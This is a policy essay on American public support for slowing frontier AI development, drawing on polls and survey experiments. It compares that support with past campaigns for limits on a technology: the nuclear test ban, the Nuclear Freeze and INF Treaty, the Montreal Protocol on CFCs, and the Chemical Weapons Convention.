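People who agree on caution may still disagree about who should enforce it. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In a 2026 Pew survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence that the U.S. government could regulate AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. Opponents of a slowdown bill could therefore attack the agency it would create instead of its popular aim.

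A survey experiment gives a better idea of how much these institutional choices matter. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person chose between nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This allowed the researchers to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

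Safety mattered most to respondents. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs, which pulls both averages toward 50 percent. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time. Their preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

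Even a 60–40 win is far narrower than Gallup's 80 to 9. Some respondents probably chose carelessly, which would make any preference look weaker, and the main analysis included people who had failed an attention check. The experiment also made innovation sound attractive, whereas Gallup's fast option came with fewer safety rules.

The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, differed from the overall pattern. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Chinese respondents' preference for safety was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.072). Respondents in both countries preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies.

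American negotiators may have some freedom in designing institutions, since people cared much more about what rules were for than about who wrote them. On average, respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. But an average effect near zero can result from strong opposing views that cancel out, and people who supported international cooperation generally were more in favor of international AI rules. The experiment also left out inspections, penalties and limits on computing power, so an American who doesn't mind "international" regulation may still object to a Chinese inspector in a Virginia data center.

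### How much does AI matter to voters?

AI was not among voters' top concerns in the 2026 midterms. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about 3 in 10 for everything else, including AI, health care, immigration and the war with Iran. In a Gallup poll reported a few days earlier, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

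In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 percent put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93 percent included inflation. These are guesses about voters, but they matter because a senator whose staff think nobody votes on AI has less reason to take on the industry.

These numbers and the 1 percent who named AI, unprompted, as the top national problem in 2025 do not show a trend, because the questions differ. Attitudes to AI have worsened, though. Quinnipiac found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a separate series, found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, but this only returned it to about its 2023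 level. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 74 percent of voters said AI would become a more important political issue, though it is easier to say that than to say AI will change one's own vote.

Salience may be low partly because people expect the harm to fall on others. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of workers worried that it might make their own jobs obsolete. The share of workers with that worry was up from 21 percent a year earlier, so salience could rise if layoffs spread. Half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything, so a lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the concern.

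Feelings about data centers are stronger. Jones' *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), a Gallup report from May, found that 7 in 10 Americans opposed a local data center and 48 percent strongly opposed one. In the Annenberg survey, where 30 percent were neutral, 49 percent were opposed and 31 percent were strongly opposed. That is still a lot of strong feeling for an AI policy issue. Among opponents in the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Those were the only reasons listed, so we can't tell from the poll how many also feared superintelligence. But cheaper power and quieter cooling might satisfy many of these people without slowing AI.

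### Would Republicans and Democrats still agree after their leaders took sides?

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people hold a mix of reasons for and against an issue rather than a settled opinion, and answer survey questions from whichever reasons come to mind. This would explain why support for caution falls when a question mentions that China could take the lead.

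People get many of these reasons from politicians, experts and journalists. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader or party about what to think on an issue people have not studied. A cue works only if a person hears it, which depends on how closely she follows politics, and then accepts it, which depends largely on whether it comes from her own side.

Suppose a Republican has two reasons to want a slowdown, jobs and loss of control, and one reason to oppose it, China. If she answers from one reason picked at random, she supports a slowdown two times out of three. If she then hears Donald Trump make two new arguments against it and accepts both, she supports it only two times out of five. A neighbour who ignores politics hears neither argument and doesn't change. Zaller's theory therefore predicts that when party leaders divide, the most attentive voters divide first. He found this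 pattern during the Vietnam War, when attentive liberals and conservatives moved apart after their leaders did.

Climate change is a discouraging precedent. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, after years of disagreement between party leaders, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about four in ten Republicans said so. Experiments also show that people take cues from party leaders. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found that Republicans were more likely to support a policy when told that Trump supported it, whether the policy was liberal or conservative.

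The party gap on AI depends on the question. It is 9 points on keeping safety rules even if that slows development, but 24 points on whether the government has done too little, perhaps because that question sounds like a criticism of a Republican administration. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73 percent of Democrats said yes, compared with 8 percent of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues tested.

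Some evidence suggests that Republican support is sturdier than the theory implies. The White House had opposed AI regulation since at least the summer of 2025, yet 63 percent of Republicans backed the Sanders-Casar bill more than a year later. Republicans also hear conflicting cues. Cappelletti observed in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that Trump's resistance to oversight puts him at odds with Elon Musk and other AI company leaders. But if AI has low salience, many Republicans may not have heard Trump's position. They would be much more likely to hear it during a fight over a particular bill.

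Democratic leaders have not settled on a position either. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) described likely presidential candidates avoiding the question in August. It also says that most Democrats who were asked about Sanders's proposed data center moratorium in late 2025 rejected it, but by the following summer candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses. So politicians sometimes follow voters, at least when voters feel strongly. Voters feel less strongly about a frontier slowdown, and a fight between party leaders would probably widen the partisan gap considerably. Advocates could reduce that risk by finding prominent Republican sponsors before the issue becomes a test of loyalty to Trump.

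### Does majority support change policy?

Even firm majorities often fail to get new laws. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They recorded whether the government adopted each change within four years, then compared the influence of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups.

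Middle-income opinion seemed to influence policy when Gilens and Page considered it alone. Once they accounted for affluent people and interest groups, its estimated effect fell almost to zero, at 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups on the same scale. Policy was also slow to change in general, and when 80 percent of the public wanted a new policy, they got it only about 43 percent of the time.

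Critics doubt that the data can separate the two groups' influence so neatly, because rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. Omar Bashir showed with simulations that the method could miss real influence by average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. Peter Enns added that average citizens can get much of what they want even without any influence, because affluent people often want it too. Gilens replied that many of the 185 disagreements were tiny, and that where the two groups were far apart, policy followed the affluent.

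This dispute matters for AI because affluent people seem less worried about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of people in households earning over $200,000 were excited about AI, compared with 29 percent in households earning under $50,000. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others did. Much of the technology industry would also lobby against a slowdown. If Gilens and Page are right, a 68 percent majority would do little to overcome that opposition unless affluent voters or other organised groups joined it. If their critics are right, ordinary voters have a better chance, but they would still have to overcome the bias toward the status quo, which here favours continued AI development.

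## How did campaigns for nuclear arms control win support?

In July 1963, Harris found that 73 percent of Americans favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons (*Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, 1963). Eleven weeks later, the Senate approved a test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19. In 1983, polls found that an average of 72 percent favoured a freeze in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, but the two governments never agreed to one. The two proposals were about equally popular, but the test ban's supporters won over the military and asked it to give up much less.

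### Fallout, milk and baby teeth

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958. The most notorious was Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954. Its yield was 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health while its own studies raised doubts. The main worry was strontium-90, a radioactive substance that passes from grass to cows and then to children through milk. This worry gave parents a stake in arms control, which had been a matter for specialists.

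In St. Louis, a group of doctors and scientists asked families to donate baby teeth so that they could measure the strontium in them. Their best-known finding is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth* presents this finding as part of what led to the treaty, but it came after the Senate vote, when children born in 1963 had not yet shed their baby teeth. Earlier results showed levels rising during the 1950s, and the physician Eric Reiss presented tooth data to the Senate in 1963, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. The appeal for teeth may have mattered as much as the data, since it gave thousands of parents a way to take part.

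Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. The group began with a newspaper advertisement in which 48 prominent Americans called for all countries to stop testing nuclear weapons. Cousins had already helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, to campaign on the issue. Stevenson lost, but President Dwight Eisenhower was worried about how testing made the United States look. He had complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

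Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about a test ban until 1958. That year the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing, which put pressure on Washington to do the same. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe also told Eisenhower that a ban was technically possible to verify and would leave the United States ahead in nearly every class of weapon. Eisenhower cared about military superiority, so he could accept that argument. The three nuclear powers began a testing moratorium that autumn.

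The pause in testing lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin and the United States followed within weeks. Most Americans wanted both countries to stop testing but did not want the United States to stop alone, and Harris later found that 82 percent approved of their country's decision to resume.

On November 1, 1961, women in 60 American cities held a one-day strike against the arms race. The organisers estimated that 50,000 took part, but Robinson's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (2021) notes that the movement's own historian could not confirm the figure. Women Strike for Peace, the network that grew out of the strike, campaigned under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison" and suggested that families threaten to cancel their milk deliveries. Accusations of communism had badly damaged SANE, so the women kept no membership lists that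 a congressional committee could demand. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of them in December 1962, supporters brought their children and handed the witnesses roses. The first witness told the congressmen about strontium in the breakfast milk. The hearing embarrassed the committee and made it harder to dismiss a test ban as a communist cause.

The protests did not stop the tests. The superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, when Women Strike for Peace was most active.

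### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a focusing event, a sudden shock that draws attention to a problem and can create a brief chance to act. John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both mentioned arms control in the messages that ended it. That December, Cousins carried a message from Kennedy to Khrushchev and talked with him for more than three hours. Khrushchev then wrote to Kennedy with new proposals for a ban on all testing.

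The obstacle to banning underground tests was verification. Countries can detect atmospheric tests from abroad, but the main evidence of an underground test is a tremor that may look like a small earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Inspection had divided the United States and the Soviet Union since the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Khrushchev considered inspectors spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position."

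Burr and Montford's documents show how close the two sides came on the number of visits a year.

| Period | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | 20 | Usually 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | Kennedy would consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a ban that left out underground tests | None |

By early 1963 the American and Soviet positions differed by only two inspections a year, although the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. A misunderstanding had made agreement harder. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken informally with a Soviet minister, without an interpreter. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets believed Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev had persuaded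 his colleagues to accept two or three, which in Putnam's terms meant he had won approval at home for a deal the other side had never offered. He felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

A technical error also pushed the American number up. After underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that small earthquakes in the Soviet Union were much more common than experts had thought, so telling them apart from tests would take more inspections. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

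Cousins went back to Khrushchev in April 1963 and, after six hours, got him to accept that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding." Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a major speech on peace and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in June, and the historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Looking Back*, calls it the catalyst for the treaty.

When talks opened in Moscow in July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators then agreed within 12 days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It also let American weapons laboratories keep working, while the ban still dealt with the fallout that had frightened parents. A similar AI agreement might cover large training runs but leave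 out small-scale research, which inspectors would find much harder to detect.

### The Joint Chiefs' price

Kennedy still needed 66 of the 99 senators who would vote, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated the treaty. In April 1963 the chiefs had argued that the United States could stay ahead only by testing "in all environments." At a meeting on July 9, Kennedy said they could speak freely at Senate hearings later. A tape described in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording on Nuclear Test Ban* (2007) shows that he feared they would take a collective position against the ban before then and that it would leak while his envoy was in Moscow.

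Even CIA director John McCone had trouble predicting how senators would vote on the treaty. Senator Clinton Anderson told him that Henry Jackson and Richard Russell, two leading Democrats on defense, would support it. At dinner that night, Jackson would not commit himself and complained about an unrelated aircraft contract, McCone recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). Russell eventually voted against the treaty.

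The chiefs agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which Time listed in its report on the hearings: an aggressive program of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing if the Soviets cheated, and better equipment for detecting secret tests. Jackson had the Senate Armed Services Committee demand the details in writing. Some officers still objected. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, told senators that the treaty was not in the country's interest. But senators who wanted military approval could cite the chiefs' support.

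Kennedy set out eight assurances in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), at the suggestion of the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders. He promised to continue underground testing "vigorously and diligently" and to maintain strong weapons laboratories. These promises were an early example of the ratification premium that Kreps and colleagues describe. They also made Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, more comfortable supporting the treaty in public.

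Kennedy also set up the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins largely directed. Its members met Kennedy on August 7 to review their advertising campaign, according to the Miller Center's *Meetings*. Cousins debated the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known scientific opponent, on television. The committee could reassure voters that the ban was safe partly because the chiefs had endorsed it.

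The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did not provide for inspectors, although 11 percent of Americans had said in a July Harris poll that they would support a ban only with inspection. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured senators that the treaty did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union, because American instruments could detect violations. The Senate approved it with 14 more votes than the required two-thirds majority.

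The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, but underground testing became routine. An essay in The New York Review of Books later argued that testing had increased and that the peace movement's greatest triumph had been "a bonanza for the military." The movement also lost its best recruiting issue, because underground tests put little strontium in milk. Women Strike for Peace turned to opposing the Vietnam War. The public had got most of what it wanted from a test ban, so activists who had hoped for a first step toward disarmament lost many of their allies.

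### How the Freeze campaign grew

Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, proposed the Nuclear Freeze to a meeting of peace groups in December 1979. Many of those groups already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union did not. Forsberg told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. She planned to sign up peace groups first, then churches, unions and professional bodies, then the wider public, and to enter elections only after that, as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

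Supporters in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in November 1980 and won in 59 of 62 towns. Other activists took resolutions to town meetings, city councils and state legislatures, where a few volunteers could get a vote within months. Of 180 Vermont town meetings that considered a freeze in March 1982, 159 approved it. The national campaign put its headquarters in St. Louis to avoid looking like an East Coast peace group. By mid-1982 it was active in three-quarters of congressional districts.

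Churches gave the campaign a respectability that peace groups could not. The National Council of Churches, the Catholic Church and most large Protestant denominations backed the nuclear freeze, and in 1983 the American Catholic bishops published a letter questioning the morality of nuclear war. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, had often been hawkish during the Cold War. But the freeze probably appealed to it for economic as well as moral reasons, because Ronald Reagan was cutting social spending while buying weapons. On June 12, 1982, nearly a million people marched in New York under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs."

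That autumn, freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states where they were on the ballot. About 60 percent of the 18 million people who voted on them were in favour, according to Outrider. Support for the freeze had averaged 12 points higher in polls, and the campaign against the measures probably explains some of the gap. Reagan's aides had set up an interdepartmental group to oppose the freeze and sent officials around the country to speak against it. Reagan said foreign agents had helped start the movement. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it.

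The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. After Democrats gained 26 seats in the midterms, the House passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. The resolution was not binding, and later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. Members who voted for both could please freeze supporters and defense hawks. The Republican Senate rejected its own freeze resolution in October.

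Opponents of the MX missile had more success because Congress had to approve funding for it every year. According to a campaigner's account published by the University of Notre Dame (2025), they helped stop a plan to base the missiles in Utah and Nevada, where ranchers and the Mormon church also objected, and the planned force eventually fell from 200 missiles to 50.

Reagan also offered frightened voters an alternative to the freeze. In March 1983, he proposed a missile defense meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* describes this as a new difficulty for activists. The Democrats endorsed the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states. Press coverage had already declined, and the campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

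### "Trust but verify" and the INF Treaty

The treaty that Reagan did sign began as an offer that some of his officials hoped Moscow would refuse. NATO planned to put new American missiles in Western Europe in 1983 to counter Soviet SS-20s, and huge crowds were protesting against them. In November 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind it, recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was at first "afraid that the Soviets would accept it." According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, another official told an activist that the administration had taken the idea from the protesters' banners.

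The Soviets refused, the American missiles arrived in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and in 1987 he dropped the demand that any deal on these missiles also restrict American missile defense. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, which came to 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones.

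Each side's inspectors counted the other's missiles at declared bases, watched them being destroyed, and could return at short notice for 13 years. A resident team also monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country. Because the treaty banned these missiles completely, even one was a violation, and inspectors did not have to decide whether a site had too many.

Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture, taught Reagan the proverb "trust but verify." He used it so often that Gorbachev teased him about it at the signing of the INF Treaty in 1987. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, and the phrase let him defend the treaty without claiming that the Soviets had become honest. It appealed most to senators who liked the terms but expected the Soviets to cheat.

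These senators took the inspection terms seriously. In May 1988, Senate leaders postponed debate on the treaty because Soviet officials were disputing what inspectors could look at. The two governments settled the dispute within days, and the Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5 later that month.

Inspection did not persuade critics who thought the treaty was a bad deal even if both sides complied. General Bernard Rogers, who had just retired as NATO's commander, argued that Europe needed the missiles to deter a Soviet attack. Many Americans who want to keep a lead over China in AI have the same kind of objection, and better monitoring would not win them over.

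Inspection also created new objections in the United States. Early in 1987, the Reagan administration demanded the right to inspect almost any suspicious site. When the Soviets signaled they might agree, American intelligence agencies, military officials and defense contractors began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their buildings. The administration dropped the demand that summer and settled for inspections of listed sites. The Pentagon later created a program to help contractors protect their secrets during inspections.

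### Did the movements change policy?

According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, Wittner has argued that public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit nuclear weapons. He points out that government action tended to follow peaks of protest. In April 1982, weeks after senators announced a nuclear freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." His communications director recalled that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defense program.

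The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes the more limited argument in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest can push a reluctant government into arms talks. The INF case strongly supports this. Reagan recalled that his first secretary of state had wanted to negotiate soon partly because of political feeling in Europe, and that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe."

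It is harder to credit the protesters with the treaty itself. They were strongest in 1982 and 1983, when the talks were failing, and the breakthrough came four years later, after the Freeze had faded. Gorbachev's rise fits the timing much better, and he accepted both the zero option and the inspectors. But Wittner argues that Western activists had won over Gorbachev himself, who met them often and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed their ideas. Gorbachev had reasons to flatter Western opinion, but he also acted on some of those ideas, stopping Soviet nuclear tests for 18 months while the United States continued its own.

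Supporters of the NATO deployments say that Moscow gave up its missiles only because it could get American ones removed in exchange. The terms of the deal fit this explanation. The protesters had tried to keep the American missiles out of Europe, and if they had succeeded in 1983, Gorbachev would have had less to gain from a deal. But the deployments alone did not produce one, and the Soviet Union first responded to them by leaving the talks.

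Reagan's own beliefs probably mattered too. He discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, when he could not run again and the protests had faded, which suggests that he believed in the idea. In 1983, though, he had told Secretary of State George Shultz that he might propose abolition if "arms control remains an issue," which seems more politically motivated. He had also opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents had negotiated.

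At the Wilson Center, the historian David Patterson and the former arms negotiator Stan Riveles agreed that the movement had influence but thought Wittner overstated it. Riveles said officials responded to activists every day and were also trying to win over the same public. Their assessment seems right for the INF Treaty. Protest helped bring Reagan into negotiations and shaped his opening offer, but a treaty on those terms in 1987 is hard to imagine without Gorbachev.

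The evidence is stronger that the movement helped bring about the 1963 treaty, though it was not the only cause. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling with persuading Kennedy, rather than the arms controllers inside government. Burr and Montford's documents show that Kennedy also had a strategic motive. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he especially wanted to isolate China. Pietrobon (2016), drawing on secret White House recordings, describes Cousins's role as important but small.

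### What the campaigns did not get

SANE's first advertisement called for an end to all tests by all countries. France and China never signed the 1963 treaty, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere. The United States continued underground tests until 1992, when Congress cut off funding. Most nuclear powers signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

The Freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons, but Reagan kept building them. The INF Treaty removed only a few percent of the world's nuclear warheads from service. Wittner counts the campaign as a success because by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had cut their arsenals. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, which would have slowed the arms race even without the campaign.

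The INF Treaty is no longer in force. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019.

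## When have governments and companies accepted limits on a useful technology?

Only governments buy nuclear weapons, so the campaigns against them are a poor guide to how companies and customers react to losing a product. Since the 1980s, countries have also phased out a class of refrigerants, banned chemical weapons and landmines, and stopped approving genetically modified crops for several years. Most of those who accepted these limits had a replacement or little use for what they gave up.

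### The ozone layer and DuPont's change of position

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and air conditioners and propelled the contents of spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, and according to a 1971 estimate, losing 1 percent of it would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

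DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. It asked the government to wait two or three years for more research, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half without waiting for that research, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). This was easy because few people depended on spray cans. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978.

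The aerosol ban made CFCs a worse business. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, found that American producers had too many factories and could not raise their real prices for more than a decade. They also lost about 20 percent of the world market, while European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Even so, DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s. New estimates of ozone loss were much lower, and the substitutes its chemists had found were either toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

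In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. Nobody had predicted so large a loss, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were responsible. But the ozone hole alarmed people more than a gradual decline had.

DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in September 1986. Its scientists had calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone, and its officials expected strict American rules whatever the company did. A global rule would at least bind its European competitors too. It would also create a market for substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. Refrigerator makers could absorb that price because the refrigerant was a small part of their costs, but they had no reason to pay it while CFCs were legal. Maxwell and Briscoe call such an alliance of environmentalists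 and companies a coalition of "the green and the greedy."

DuPont remained a cautious ally, telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation," according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study. Environmental groups still welcomed its support. When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, an environmental group's lawyer said "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

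The American government had its own reasons to limit CFCs. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge President Reagan to seek the virtual elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals. Reagan's budget office resisted CFC controls until the Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The EPA estimated that halving CFC use would cost the United States $21 billion and bring Americans benefits worth $1,373 billion if the country acted alone, or $3,575 billion if the rest of the world joined in.

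Sunstein thinks these figures largely explain the treaty's success. Many international problems are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each country gains by cheating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none cheated. Ozone depletion wasn't a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because cutting CFCs was worthwhile for it even if no other country cut them.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s and gave poorer ones ten more years. UNEP's *Article 4*, the part of the treaty on trade, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later to stop importing some products that contained them. A country that stayed out to export CFCs would therefore lose most of its customers.

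China and India had contributed little to ozone depletion and did not want to pay for more expensive chemicals. They joined the Montreal Protocol only after a 1990 meeting in London, where rich countries set up a fund to help with the costs and promised to share substitute technology. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) credits the treaty's success to those concessions.

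The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83 to 0 in March 1988, after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. Governments had agreed to halve CFC use just before the first strong evidence arrived that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. But they had a specific chemical mechanism to go on, and they could tighten the agreement as measurements came in. At the London meeting, they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

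### Chemical companies and their inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, forbids members to make, keep or use poison gas. Commercial chemical companies didn't sell poison gas, so the ban cost them no sales. They worried more about the inspections. Inspectors had to be able to enter commercial plants because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses (one goes into both mustard gas and ballpoint ink).

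American companies helped write the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Fred Webber, who led the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators that his members had started with many of the same concerns as the treaty's critics, especially about trade secrets, but had then worked on the procedures and "put those protocols to live-fire tests over and over again," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. Under the final rules, a plant facing a short-notice inspection can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, as long as it tries to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

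The chemical industry also had a reputation to protect after Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s with weapons made partly from Western ingredients. Exports mattered too, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. In a letter in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned that the industry could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales if the Senate did not act.

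Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention had reasonable objections. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that inspectors could visit businesses that merely used fertilizers or pesticides, and that companies would face heavy costs. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out that Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not signed. The Clinton administration had to withdraw the treaty from the Senate in September 1996, when Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, publicly opposed it.

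The treaty was due to take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States, which gave both sides a deadline. Clinton's officials and Senate Republicans agreed on 28 conditions. These capped the American contribution to the inspectorate, kept American export controls in place, committed the Pentagon to strong chemical defenses and let troops keep using tear gas in some situations. Clinton also agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted. Dole endorsed the treaty on April 23. The next day, Clinton promised in writing to consider leaving if other members used the treaty to spread chemical weapons technology.

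The Senate approved the treaty that same day, April 24, by 74 votes to 26, with the support of all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans. Helms had also wanted to keep the United States out until Russia and several hostile states had joined, but senators voted that down.

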